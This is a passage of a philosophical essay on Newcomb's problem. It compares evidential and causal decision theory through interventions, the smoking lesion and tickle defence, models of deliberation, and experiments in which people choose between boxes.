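In the upper line, the chooser's state of mind connects her choice to the contents, so her choice is evidence about the contents. In the lower line, the intervention causes her choice instead, so nothing connects it to the contents. If the probability that the million is there is 0.5, EDT values intervening to take one box at $500,000 and intervening to take both at $501,000, so it now agrees with CDT on taking both.

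Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that this explains much of the dispute between the two camps. Both sides can calculate expected value as EDT does, but one conditions on the event of taking a certain option, and the other on an action that brings this event about. According to a passage Stern quotes in *The Chances of Choices*, when the two sides recommend different choices, "they differ about whether an action is an intervention".

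Stern grants that a chooser has no reason to think herself an exception to the predictor's record, and so no reason to believe that she is intervening. But he notes that a two-boxer can reply that a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention, and that standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the chooser should be confident that she is not really choosing, but should decide as if she were. The former officer, by contrast, doubts the record because of something she knows about herself.

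It is hard to see what the intervention would be in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz describes an experiment in which researchers pay people to take a substance, so that whether they take it doesn't depend on their general concern for their health. The payment comes from outside, as does the force on X's finger. The chooser in Newcomb's problem has only her own deliberation, and earlier choosers deliberated too. If all their choices had been interventions, no predictor could have been right more than half the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. The limit in the table applies here too, so at R = 0.99 no more than about one choice in fifty could have been an intervention.

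### When the chances are unknown

Stern also finds a gap in the argument. An event can be evidence about another that has no causal connection with it, if someone is unsure of the chances. He imagines two weather forecasters, one of whom is right. The pessimist gives a 0.8 chance to rain in New Orleans and a 0.8 chance to bad air in Shanghai on the same day. The optimist gives 0.4 to each. Both treat the two events as independent. Someone who trusts the forecasters equally begins with a probability of 0.6 for bad air in Shanghai. If she then sees rain in New Orleans, the pessimist becomes twice as likely to be right as the optimist, and her probability for bad air rises to

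(2/3) × 0.8 + (1/3) × 0.4 = 0.667

Prediction from group statistics has the same structure. A chooser's act is evidence about the prediction only while she is unsure of both her group's one-boxing rate and how the predictor treats the group. Even if she were intervening, her choice could still be evidence if she thought her chance of intervening to take one box varied with her group's unknown rate.

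To close the gap, Stern considers two further requirements for a genuine choice. The first is that the chooser be certain of her chance of choosing each option. She then cannot learn anything about that chance from her choice, so d is zero. The second, stricter requirement is that every option have the same chance. A person who is certain that her chance of taking one box is 0.5, whatever others in her group do, has the same probabilities as the former officer who is sure she isn't typical.

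Stern proposes equal chances because being certain of the chances is not enough when the chooser has evidence about an effect of her choice. Suppose a reliable oracle tells her she will not leave empty-handed. Before she hears this, the million has probability 0.5, and she is equally likely to intervene to take one box or both. Afterwards, the million is certain to be there if she takes one box, but its probability is still 0.5 if she takes both. So d is 0.5, even though she is intervening. The news also lowers the chance that she will take one box from 1/2 to 1/3, so she no longer has a genuine choice under the stricter requirement.

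The requirement of equal chances is demanding because, as Stern acknowledges, upbringing, genes and personality often dispose people to choose in particular ways. He doesn't insist that the requirement is true. If it is false, he says, this might be the start of an interventionist argument against CDT's recommendations.

### What predictability changes

Gallow's reply to Stern was that predictability matters only to EDT's advice. With R = 0.9 and an evenly undecided chooser, the recommendations are:

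| | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Her choice is predictable | One box, by $799,000 | Both boxes, by $1,000 |
| Her choice is an intervention | Both boxes, by $1,000 | Both boxes, by $1,000 |

This reply seems right about what two-boxers believe. Lewis expected to find the opaque box empty, and he would have had no reason to expect this if he had thought the predictor couldn't foresee his choice. In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Hitchcock argues that one moral of Glymour and Meek's paper is that CDT should be understood in terms of interventions. That reading is compatible with Gallow's reply, because a follower of CDT can evaluate each option as if she were intervening without believing that she is.

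Whether the problem is valid depends on what the chooser believes and on how we describe her options. If she is certain that she is intervening, and no uncertainty about the chances restores the correlation, then d is zero and she doesn't face a Newcomb problem, however good the predictor's record is. Stern's two-boxer isn't certain that she is intervening. Given everything she knows, the prediction is correct with probability R whether she takes one box or both, so the knowledge condition holds for those options. It fails only if we replace them with "genuinely decide to take one box" and "genuinely decide to take both". Gallow holds that predictability affects validity only by changing EDT's advice, so a two-boxer who follows CDT doesn't need to claim that she is an exception. A chooser who follows EDT would take both boxes only if she were almost certain that the predictor's record did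 not apply to her.

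## The smoking lesion and the chooser who knows her own desires

A chooser can be entirely typical and still learn nothing from her choice if she already knows why she will make it. Philosophers came to this idea through a medical example that developed from Nozick's story about a gene for both scholarly habits and early death.

In Ahmed's version, which Neal quotes, Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She believes that smokers get lung cancer more often only because a lesion tends to cause both the smoking and the cancer. She would prefer to smoke whether or not she gets cancer, though she cares far more about avoiding cancer than about smoking. CDT recommends smoking, since that is better for her with or without the lesion, and Neal knows of nobody who disagrees. But anyone who sees her light a cigarette should think it more likely that she has the lesion, so EDT seems to recommend that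 she abstain.

### A craving she can notice

Defenders of EDT usually reply that the lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving. If Susan feels the craving, she already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking adds no more, so she might as well enjoy the cigarette. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, because the craving is like a tickle that she notices before she acts.

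Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 people have the lesion. Of these, 4,000 have the craving, and so do 1,000 of the people without the lesion. Nine in ten people with the craving smoke, as do one in ten without it. The lesion affects who smokes only through the craving. Half of the people with the lesion get cancer, and nobody else does.

| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with cancer |
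|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the craving | 4,500 | 1,800 (40%) | 500 | 200 (40%) |
| Without the craving | 500 | 50 (10%) | 4,500 | 450 (10%) |
| Everyone | 5,000 | 1,850 (37%) | 5,000 | 650 (13%) |

In the whole population, smokers are nearly three times as likely as non-smokers to get cancer. But smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to get cancer if we compare only people with the craving, or only people without it.

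Let smoking be worth 1 unit to Susan, and let cancer cost her 100. If she has no idea whether she has the craving, EDT gives

V(smoke) = 1 − 0.37 × 100 = −36

V(abstain) = −0.13 × 100 = −13

and recommends abstaining. If she knows that she has it, EDT gives

V(smoke) = 1 − 0.40 × 100 = −39

V(abstain) = −0.40 × 100 = −40

and recommends smoking, as CDT does. The craving screens off smoking from cancer.

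But she has to be very sure that she has it. If she is 99 per cent confident, her probability of cancer is still 0.400 if she smokes and 0.375 if she abstains, and that difference outweighs the pleasure of smoking. With these figures, EDT recommends smoking only if her confidence is above about 99.6 per cent.

The defence protects EDT by showing that the example does not test it. Ahmed remarks that someone who can sense the craving isn't in a real smoking lesion problem, and Neal finds this the more useful view. Neal also doubts that the craving explains why nearly everyone thinks Susan should smoke. He suspects that people apply CDT intuitively, and that defenders of EDT then look for a non-causal explanation.

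According to Schwarz (2021), in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, the tickle defence assumes that the gene or lesion works through a desire and that the agent knows her own desires. Bas van Fraassen questioned the first assumption by imagining a gene that affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed answered that the agent in this case can only choose between trying to smoke and not smoking. Trying to smoke, unlike smoking, would not be evidence of the gene, so EDT would recommend trying. Schwarz accepts this answer and is more worried about the second assumption.

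### Eells's general argument

In 1981 and 1982, Ellery Eells argued that a sufficiently self-aware rational person always has evidence similar to the craving. He assumed that a common cause can lead a rational person to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act seem best. On that assumption, if she knows what she believes and wants, acting gives her no further evidence about whether the common cause is present.

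Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets the argument out in formulas. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, which philosophers call a metatickle. Let C be the common cause, A the act and S the state she cares about, such as cancer. Eells's assumption is that

P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

Independence works in both directions, so the act is no evidence about the common cause either:

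P(C | A and T) = P(C | not A and T)

If the act was evidence about the state only by way of the common cause, it follows that

P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)

An agent who knows T must use probabilities conditional on T, so she should choose the same act under EDT and CDT. This holds even if she doesn't know whether the common cause is present. Given her craving, Susan has an 80 per cent chance of having the lesion whether she smokes or not.

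In Newcomb's problem, the common cause is whatever feature of the chooser the predictor detected. If that feature influences her choice only through beliefs and desires she knows she has, d is zero and she should take both boxes under either rule. Her knowledge of herself then violates the knowledge condition, even if the predictor has an excellent record and she knows nothing about its method.

Schwarz sees no good reason to think that a rational person must know her own desires. Ahmed, citing Paul Horwich, had suggested that nobody could apply a decision rule without this knowledge. Schwarz replies that decision theory requires only that she choose the act with the highest expected value given her actual beliefs and desires, which she could do without being able to say what they are. He adds that, according to many popular psychological theories, unknown desires drive much of what people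 do.

Another of Ahmed's arguments requires less self-knowledge. Suppose Susan knows that smoking would be worse news than abstaining, and that if she abstains, it will be for this reason. If she abstains, she learns only that bad news deters her, which is not evidence about whether she has the lesion. So smoking would not be worse news than abstaining, which contradicts the supposition.

Schwarz tries to construct a case that avoids both arguments. In it, a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that people with the gene would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Everyone with the gene smokes. The agent doesn't have the gene but doesn't know this. Abstaining would show her that she is free of it, so EDT recommends abstaining, while CDT recommends smoking. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the case is coherent. The agent must be unable to tell whether she would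 accept getting cancer in order to smoke, although she could apparently find out by asking herself. It is much easier to believe that someone doesn't know exactly how strong an ordinary craving is, and the figures for Susan show that a little uncertainty can be enough.

### Whether deliberation supplies the knowledge

Eells did not at first explain how the agent comes to know her beliefs and desires. Richard Jeffrey, who had developed EDT, suggested that she acts on the ones she has when she finishes deliberating, not on those she started with. The philosopher Brian Skyrms then modelled deliberation as the agent repeatedly revising her probability of performing each act. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), Huttegger reviews this work and proposes his own model.

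Let x be the chooser's probability that she will take both boxes. Skyrms assumed that x rises while two-boxing has the higher value under EDT and falls while one-boxing does. He also assumed, in the spirit of Eells, that once she is certain of her act, she has already learned everything she could learn from it. The evidential difference d therefore shrinks to zero as x approaches 0 or 1.

These assumptions do not generally lead to two-boxing. Suppose, for illustration, that

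d = 3.2 × x × (1 − x)

which makes d equal to 0.8 when she is evenly undecided. With the usual prizes, one-boxing has the higher value as long as d is above 0.001, so x falls. At x = 0.0003, d is down to about 0.001 and the two options are equally good. If x fell any further, two-boxing would become the better option and x would rise again. So she ends up about 99.97 per cent sure that she will take one box but, in Skyrms's phrase, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Deliberation makes her certain of taking both only if she was already more than about 99.97 per cent sure of it when she began.

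Eells replied in 1984 with a model in which the agent also feels some urgency to decide, which makes her avoid indecision as time goes on. He argued that she would then take both boxes. Huttegger objects that this urgency is not part of her beliefs or preferences about the outcomes, so Eells had in effect proposed a new decision theory. Huttegger also doubts that urgency alone would make her choose two boxes rather than one.

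Huttegger's own solution separates d from x. He assumes that the chooser keeps learning about her attitudes whichever way she is leaning, so d shrinks as deliberation continues, and stays at zero if it gets there. Suppose d starts at 0.8 and halves with each round of reflection. After nine rounds d is about 0.0016, and she is still moving towards one box. After the tenth, d is about 0.0008, two-boxing has become the better option, and x rises until she is certain she will take both boxes. Her final probability for the million is the same for both choices. In Huttegger's simplest version that probability is one half, but under other assumptions she finishes certain that the opaque box is empty.

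This result does not depend on the details of how she deliberates, but it does require d to keep shrinking, which the model assumes without explaining. Schwarz gives a reason to doubt this assumption in discussing Ahmed's suggestion that someone who decides to smoke thereby discovers her desire to smoke. He says that if she is certain she will smoke, EDT can no longer assign a value to abstaining, and if she is only fairly confident, smoking is still bad news. Huttegger can avoid the first problem by treating certainty as a limit that the agent approaches. The second problem remains unless reflection teaches her something about her motives beyond how likely she is to act on them.

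Huttegger accepts that it sometimes won't. Deliberation can cycle without settling, or the predictor may know more than the chooser does about how she decides. In that case she regards her choice as partly the product of hidden factors, and she doesn't expect to act with what Huttegger calls "integrity", which means acting purely on her beliefs, her desires and the rule she accepts. EDT and CDT may then still disagree. He treats this predicament as unusual, but a person who faces a predictor with an impressive record has some reason to think she is in it.

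Lewis granted that a fully rational agent who knows herself cannot face a Newcomb problem, but he thought decision theory "should not be limited to apply only to the fully rational agent". Someone might not know exactly how strong her desires are, or might act partly on something other than her desires. Huttegger answers that he is comparing the best versions of the two theories, and that people may also find it hard to supply the causal beliefs that CDT requires. That is a fair defence of his project, but Lewis's point matters more to whether a Newcomb problem is valid, since the choosers are human beings.

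Khan finds that Huttegger's method does not reconcile EDT with CDT in every problem. In Death in Damascus, Death has predicted which of two cities a traveller will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. Surviving is worth 10 units to her, and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo lowers her payoff by 1. On Joyce's version of CDT, she flees with probability 0.474. Under Huttegger's dynamics, she reaches that figure only if her deliberation follows a very specific path. If she starts out thinking that Death is 99 per cent reliable about each choice, and her conditional probabilities approach each other by the most direct route, she becomes certain that she will stay. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, every path on which d goes to zero leads to two-boxing.

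### A lesion that changes the decision rule

All these arguments treat the agent's decision rule as fixed. But two people with the same beliefs and desires can choose differently if one follows EDT and the other CDT. A lesion could therefore affect smoking by influencing which rule people find convincing. Nozick discussed a scenario of this kind in 1969, and Neal thinks it is closer to Newcomb's problem than the usual version is. The description of Newcomb's problem already specifies what choosers believe about the set-up and that they all want the money.

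In Neal's story, everyone once believed, mistakenly, that smoking was correlated with cancer but didn't cause it. Everyone also wanted to smoke, though much less than they wanted to avoid cancer. Some smoked and some abstained. Researchers later discovered that the correlation was real. A trial that randomly assigned people to smoke or abstain found no difference in cancer rates, so smoking was not the cause. Interviews found that smokers and non-smokers had the same beliefs and desires. The only explanation left is that something affects both cancer and the rule people use to decide.

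Suppose that half of the population has the lesion. Nine in ten people with the lesion follow CDT and smoke, while nine in ten without it follow EDT and abstain. As before, half of the people with the lesion get cancer. The cancer rate is then 45 per cent among smokers and 5 per cent among non-smokers. Everyone has the craving, so Susan learns nothing by noticing hers. Under EDT, smoking has a value of −44 and abstaining has a value of −5.

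Ahmed thinks it absurd that a lesion could work in this way. A realistic lesion, he argues, would also make people smoke if they had never heard of it, and for them EDT and CDT do not disagree. It must therefore act by some route other than the decision rule. Neal agrees that this is true of the case Ahmed has in mind, but in his own story everybody knows about the correlation, so there are no such people. (He also finds it odd that Ahmed elsewhere lets a common cause affect how people deliberate, when discussing the Prisoner's Dilemma.)

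Eells gave a different reason. He held that a rational agent will believe the common cause can affect a rational person's beliefs and desires but not her choice of rule. Khan reports that Eells thought whatever makes her rational, such as her training and genetic make-up, would overwhelm any influence of the common cause on that choice.

Neal replies that this works only if everyone involved is perfectly rational, not merely trying to be. They must all have settled whether EDT or CDT is correct, without making any mistakes. Neal's conditions already exclude a pool made up entirely of such people, since they would all make the same choice. Real people are not like this, since whichever side of the debate is wrong has stayed wrong for decades despite careful thought.

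Eells could reply that only the agent has to be rational, and that she can believe that she is rational while doubting that others are. But in Neal's story, people with the lesion think that CDT is rational, people without it think that EDT is, and both groups are equally sure of their judgement. Unless she already knows which rule is correct, she cannot work out which group she belongs to from her conviction that she is rational.

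The case requires that Susan is still making up her mind. Suppose she were certain that she followed EDT. Her risk of cancer would be 5 per cent whether she smoked or not, and EDT would recommend smoking. If every follower of EDT reasoned like this, they would all smoke and the correlation would disappear. So the story works best for people who are still unsure how to decide, as are many people who think about Newcomb's problem.

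Neal believes that Susan should smoke here too. He asks the reader to imagine noticing that people who seem to decide rationally get cancer more often than those who seem irrational. Hardly anyone would try to avoid cancer by deliberately deciding badly. A follower of EDT might accept that Susan should abstain in the new story, but would then have to explain why the craving matters so much, since people who think Susan should smoke in the original case don't usually ask whether she can feel a craving.

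### Bermúdez's challenge

Gallow points out that Eells meant to defend EDT, not to show that Newcomb problems don't exist. In *Does Newcomb's Problem Actually Exist?*, Bermúdez uses a closely related argument to conclude that they don't. He sets aside stories about mysterious predictors because he doubts that sceptics of the problem would gain much from ever more elaborate explanations of the predictors' powers. Instead, he examines real situations that philosophers have proposed as Newcomb problems and argues that none of them qualifies.

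His reason is that once the chooser has gathered the available information, she learns nothing new from her act. That information includes what she can learn by introspection, as in the tickle defence, and anything she can find out by other means.

He challenges people to produce a fully described case if they think that Newcomb's problem forces us to rethink evidential approaches to decision theory. The description must account for what the chooser knows, as well as include a predictor with an impressive record.

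The weak point in the argument is the step from having the available information to having enough of it. A Calvinist can find out how strongly something tempts him. But if he believes that God gave the elect the strength to resist rather than weaker temptations, he learns nothing about his salvation until he sees whether he resists. Schwarz also thinks that Calvinists face a real Newcomb problem. Neal answers the challenge with a predictor that relies on group statistics. In that case too, introspection cannot supply the missing fact, which is how a group chooses.

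Schwarz offers another set-up, with $10 in the transparent box and $1,000 or nothing in the opaque one. Any money the chooser gets goes to her favourite charity. She has just swallowed a pill that stops her forming memories for a few minutes. The experimenter tells her that she faced the same choice yesterday, after taking the same pill, and that the opaque box contains $1,000 today only if she took only the opaque box then. She has seen him predict other people correctly in this way. Schwarz thinks many people in her position would be more than 80 per cent confident that the experimenter was telling the truth. She can't remember yesterday's choice, so today's choice is good evidence of what she chose then.

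She must also be sure that today is the last round, but she has seen people face the boxes on many successive days. If her choice today might determine what is in tomorrow's box, taking one box could earn her charity another $1,000, so CDT may recommend it. The experimenter could promise that there will be no round tomorrow. But he says that she received the same information yesterday, so he must have made the same promise then, and it was false.

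### Shafir and Tversky's participants

In Shafir and Tversky's experiment with the fictitious MIT program, we can ask what real people knew about a supposed prediction. The program had supposedly analysed the earlier questions, which were mostly about Prisoner's Dilemma games. In the final problem, Box A held 20 points, and Box B held 250 points or nothing. Participants told the person in charge their preference before pressing a key to see the result, supposedly so that the program could not change its guess.

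Anyone who believed the claimed success rates and applied them to herself had d = 0.92 − 0.17 = 0.75. EDT then recommends taking Box B alone by

250 × 0.75 − 20 = 167.5 points

In fact, 26 of the 40 participants took only Box B.

Besides the small stakes, Neal lists other ways the experiment failed to meet his conditions. The claimed accuracy differed between one-boxers (92 per cent) and two-boxers (83 per cent), which he regards as a minor fault because both figures are high. The participants apparently believed the false message, which might satisfy his requirement that they believe the description, but their belief was not well founded. They may also have been pursuing something other than money, and some may have felt they shouldn't take up much time.

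He cannot tell whether the knowledge condition held for the participants. Ahmed thinks it did not, and suggests that they believed the program detected the cause of their initial inclinations. A participant could feel her own inclination, so, as with Susan's craving, she would learn nothing more about the prediction from her final choice. Under EDT, as under CDT, she should then take both boxes.

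Neal accepts the reasoning but sees little evidence that participants thought this. The message said only that the program analysed the pattern of their preferences, which could equally reveal how they would decide after reflection. Schwarz also disagrees with Ahmed and thinks the participants arguably did face a Newcomb problem. If Ahmed is right, the 26 people who took only Box B went against EDT as well as CDT.

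Shafir and Tversky afterwards found a rule that predicted participants' choices from their earlier answers. It would have been right about roughly 18 of the 26 one-boxers and 10 of the 14 two-boxers. One more mistake about a two-boxer would have lowered its accuracy for them from 71 to 64 per cent. Even so, figures like these would give d = 0.41, far above the 0.08 at which EDT switches to one-boxing with these prizes. But every participant knew her own earlier answers. If someone had told her the rule, she could have worked out its prediction, and she would have learned nothing more about it from her choice. A program that used the rule could therefore have given her a Newcomb problem only as long as she didn't know the rule.

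In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky themselves interpreted the choices as a failure to reason through the consequences. They discussed "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something they do not really believe they can. On this reading, the one-boxers were not following EDT either.

### Later experiments

Participants' answers depend heavily on how researchers present the problem. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two experiments with imaginary prizes of $1,000 and $1 million. In the first, 84.8 per cent of 99 people took the equivalent of one box, compared with 33.7 per cent of 92 people in the second. In the second experiment, the researchers explained that the machine had collected information about people before they arrived, and asked comprehension questions about all four outcomes instead of only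 the two in which the prediction was right. They also recruited people through a different website. In both experiments, they excluded about 70 per cent of the original participants for failing checks or comprehension questions.

The researchers suspect that many one-boxers tacitly assume a causal link between their choice and the money. People who assume this do not accept causal independence, so their choices are not evidence of how people respond to a Newcomb problem.

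The researchers also asked participants to imagine waking up with no memory of their choice, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. A two-boxer who thinks her choice is evidence about the million should hope to learn that she took one box. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had taken both. This is what one would expect from people who thought the million was equally likely either way, and for them EDT and CDT would have agreed. But some may have wanted to hear that they had chosen sensibly.

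Naito and Shirado used real money, though only the $1 and $3 described earlier. They told some participants that a random device, not an AI's prediction, had determined what was in the box. Both rules then recommend taking the guaranteed dollar as well, yet 26 per cent of these participants in the first study and about 15 per cent in the second took only the box. Belief in a prediction therefore raised one-boxing by 15 percentage points in the first study and nearly 30 in the second, but it does not explain all of it. Shafir and Tversky had no similar comparison, so it is hard to say how many of their 26 one-boxers were responding to the program's record.

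In another of their studies, 201 people made the choice five times, seeing the result after each round. For some of them, the supposed AI predicted two-boxing every time, so the box was always empty. One-boxing declined, but 30.6 per cent of this group still took only the box in the last round. Across the whole study, participants estimated the AI's accuracy at about 58 per cent, below the two-thirds needed for EDT to recommend one-boxing with these prizes. So EDT does not seem to explain these choices. A person who noticed that the box was always empty would have no reason under either rule to leave the dollar.

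None of these studies made a genuine prediction about anyone. Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015) came closer in *Real-world implementation of Newcomb’s thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*. They recorded how participants moved a computer mouse while the task was being explained and while they were choosing, and could predict choices with 73 per cent accuracy before people made them. If that is an overall figure, it does not establish the accuracy for each choice, because a forecaster could reach it by always naming the same option if 73 per cent of people chose it. The movements also suggested that people who hesitated were drawn to both options. If the movements reveal only a leaning that a participant can already feel, Ahmed's objection applies and her final choice gives her no new evidence. If they reveal a hesitation she is not aware of, her choice can still be evidence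 about what a predictor would have put in the box.

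## A chooser who knows what she is about to do

A chooser usually has a fair idea of what she will do by the end of her deliberations. The knowledge condition has to allow for this, because her background knowledge includes how her deliberations are going. Her foreknowledge could spoil a Newcomb problem, since a choice she already knows she will make can hardly be news to her. Whether it does depends on how she comes to know.

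### Growing confidence

Let x be the chooser's probability that she will take one box. As long as the knowledge condition holds, her probability for the million is, as before,

P(million | B) = xR + (1 − x)(1 − R)

At R = 0.9, her probability that the predictor expected one box is 0.82 when she is 90 per cent sure of taking one box and 0.892 when she is 99 per cent sure. But the probabilities conditional on each choice need not change. At 99 per cent, she gives 0.891 to taking one box as predicted and 0.099 to taking one box when the predictor expected both. The remaining 0.01 splits in the same 9 to 1 ratio, with 0.009 for taking both as predicted and 0.001 for taking both when the predictor expected one. The prediction is still correct with probability 0.9 given either choice, so d is still 0.8.

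Under EDT, taking one box is therefore still worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000, although the chooser is now fairly sure that the million is there. Under CDT, the values have risen to $892,000 for one box and $893,000 for both, so two-boxing is ahead by the usual $1,000.

The calculation fails only when x is 0 or 1. EDT then can't assign a value to the option she is certain to reject, as with Schwarz's smoker, because the usual definition of conditional probability would require dividing by zero. It helps to treat certainty as a limit, as Huttegger does. P(million | both boxes and B) is 0.1 however close x comes to 1, so it seems natural to keep 0.1 when x is 1.

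A more serious difficulty can arise well before she is certain. Suppose that 1,000 people are 99 per cent sure they will take one box, and that 990 do so and ten change their minds. If the predictor detected only their earlier leaning, and filled the box for nine in ten of them, 891 of the one-boxers find the million, and so do nine of the ten who switched. A chooser who knows she is one of these people has a probability of 0.9 for the million whichever choice she makes, so d is zero. This is the tickle defence again, with her confidence in place of the craving. For the knowledge condition to hold, the predictor must have left the box empty for nine of the ten who switched, and so must have foreseen most of the changes of mind.

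### Leaving the choice to chance

A chooser might instead know that she is going to use a random device. Neal gives an example in which everybody does so. Half the choosers take one box with probability 0.8, the other half take one box with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the two kinds apart perfectly but cannot foresee what the devices will do. It predicts one box for the first half and both for the second. Among 1,000 people, the results would be:

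| | Take one box | Take both boxes | Opaque box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of 0.8 for one box | 400 | 100 | Full |
| Odds of 0.2 for one box | 100 | 400 | Empty |

The predictor is right about 400 of the 500 one-boxers and 400 of the 500 two-boxers, so R = 0.8. But someone who has settled on odds of 0.8, and knows how the predictor works, can deduce that the million is there. For her, the prediction is correct with probability 1 if the device selects one box and 0 if it selects both. The knowledge condition fails, and d is zero. Under both rules, she should ignore the device and take both boxes. But if she did, she would no longer be using the odds from which she deduced that the million is there, so the example requires people who abide by the device's result.

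EDT and CDT still disagree about which odds to adopt. Under EDT, choosing odds of 0.8 is worth $1,000,200, because it shows that the box is full and leaves a 0.2 chance of the extra thousand. Choosing odds of 0.2 is worth $800. Under CDT, the contents are fixed, and odds of 0.2 are better by $600 because they give her the extra thousand more often. So the chooser still faces a Newcomb problem, but its options are the odds, and she faces it before she commits herself to a device.

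Neal suggests that one could accommodate people who randomise by weakening the knowledge condition to

P(correct | B) = R

Here B includes any decision to randomise, but the probability is no longer conditional on the act. The chooser with odds of 0.8 satisfies this condition, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and so does the chooser with odds of 0.2. The philosophy student whom Cassandra asked only about her studies would also satisfy it if she were 99 per cent sure that she would take both boxes. She knows the opaque box is empty, so the prediction is correct exactly when she takes both, which has probability 0.99, Cassandra's advertised accuracy. The weaker condition can therefore hold for someone for whom EDT and CDT agree, so it cannot replace the original as a test of validity.

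Nozick avoided the issue by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anybody who randomises. Neal finds this unmotivated, and compares it to a rule against using logarithms while deliberating. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson supposes that if the predictor expects someone to take one box with probability p, it fills the box with the same probability p. If she is sure that the predictor will foresee her odds correctly, the value of adopting odds of p is

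EDT: 1,000,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p)

CDT: 1,000,000 × P(million) + 1,000 × (1 − p)

EDT recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0, so they still conflict, but the predictor is no longer reliable. Its forecast matches the act with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 for somebody who takes one box with probability 0.8 and one half for somebody who tosses a fair coin. If an observer can find out what probabilities people use, one could instead count a prediction of one box as correct whenever p is at least one half, and a prediction of both boxes as correct whenever p is at most one half. The predictor in Neal's example would then be right about everyone.

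Choosers usually have no reason to randomise, because the familiar arguments favour one option or the other, and someone who finds them equally good can simply pick. A person could "randomise" in her head, for instance by taking one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She wouldn't know the result until she did the sum, but it was settled long ago, and a predictor who could foresee that she would use this method might know it. Her choice could then still be evidence about the contents, unlike a choice made with a device that nobody can predict.

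### Jeffrey's argument that this is not a decision

Jeffrey changed his mind about Newcomb's problem more than once. He had accepted it as a genuine decision problem and thought that two-boxing was correct. To get that answer from his theory, he proposed in 1983 that an act should be "ratifiable", roughly, that it must still look best to someone who is sure she has chosen it. He found that this test failed in some cases. He later argued, in his chapter *Decision*, that Newcomb problems are not decision problems at all. *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (Slezak 2005) dates this change of view to 2004.

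A person making a decision changes the probabilities of her acts as she moves towards one of them, and she expects other probabilities to change as a result. If she thinks an act promotes some state, the probability of the state given the act should stay constant while the probability of the act varies. Jeffrey calls this constancy rigidity. For example, someone deciding whether to water a plant becomes more confident that it will survive as she becomes more confident that she will water it, but her probability that it survives if watered stays the same. The reverse probability, that she watered the plant given that it survives, has to change.

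Jeffrey's complaint is that Newcomb problems supply too many fixed probabilities. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 past players took one box and 900 took both, and that R = 0.9. The predictor filled the box for 90 of the one-boxers and also, by mistake, for 90 of the two-boxers. Half of the people who found a million were therefore one-boxers. If the chooser adopts all these frequencies as her own probabilities, they determine how likely she is to take one box. With m₁ and m₂ for the probabilities of the million given one-boxing and two-boxing, and s for the probability of one-boxing given the million,

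P(one box) / P(both boxes) = (s × m₂) / ((1 − s) × m₁) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.9) = 1/9

Her probability of taking one box is 0.1, and she cannot change it without giving up at least one of the frequencies. She therefore cannot reasonably regard the choice as hers to make.

But she does not need to adopt s. EDT uses only m₁ and m₂, which are also the only probabilities the knowledge condition fixes. The share of millions that went to one-boxers depends on how popular one-boxing was among earlier players, and she can let s vary in her own case as she decides. Jeffrey grants that the formula determines nothing unless all the values on its right-hand side are fixed.

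He has a further reason for thinking that m₁ and m₂ should be the ones to change. In 1959 the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously the idea that a gene might incline its carriers both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. In Jeffrey's version, smokers with the bad variant carry on smoking with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2. For smokers with the good variant, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01. A smoker who thinks there is a 0.3 chance that she has the bad variant should give cancer a probability of 0.093 if she carries on and 0.025 if she quits. As she becomes surer which variant she has, both figures approach 0.2 if it is the bad one, or 0.01 if it is the good one. Meanwhile her probability of carrying on moves from 0.62 towards 0.9 or 0.5, and it cannot go outside that range. She is finding out how her mind is already made up, and she cannot settle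 whether she quits or carries on by deciding.

For Newcomb's problem he imagines an urn that contains tickets marked "1" and "2" in unknown proportions. The chooser's act and the prediction are independent draws from it. If every proportion is equally likely at first, drawing a "1" gives her a probability of 2/3 that the predictor drew a "1" as well, so the accuracy is 2/3 and d is 1/3. As she deliberates, her probability shifts towards urns with mostly one kind of ticket. Jeffrey describes this shift with a parameter t that grows from zero, and his formulas give

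d = 1 / (t + 3)

At t = 997, d is 0.001, and the options are equally good under EDT. After that, EDT recommends two boxes, even if she is almost certain that she will take one.

The urn works like a group whose rate of one-boxing she does not know, and her choice stops being evidence once she learns the rate. But she may not learn the rate by deliberating. Jeffrey assumes that she does, because he treats her growing confidence as a discovery about the urn. If she instead gains confidence by weighing the arguments, and learns nothing about the urn beyond what she could infer from her coming choice, m₁ and m₂ stay at 2/3 and 1/3 and EDT still recommends one box.

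Jeffrey compares Newcomb problems to M. C. Escher's picture of a staircase that climbs continuously and returns to its starting point. Each step looks sound, he says, but "there is no way to make sense of the whole picture". Slezak extends the comparison to argue that neither choice can be right, because the story describes an uncaused link between choice and prediction. The link may be uncaused if the predictor has supernatural powers, but Neal's predictor reaches an accuracy of 0.77 by counting how people in two groups choose.

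### Joyce's reply

In a 2007 paper, Joyce answered Jeffrey by arguing that someone who is deliberating is "in a position to legitimately ignore any evidence" about what she is likely to do. He called this the evidential autonomy thesis. Liu and Price quote the paper at length in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019).

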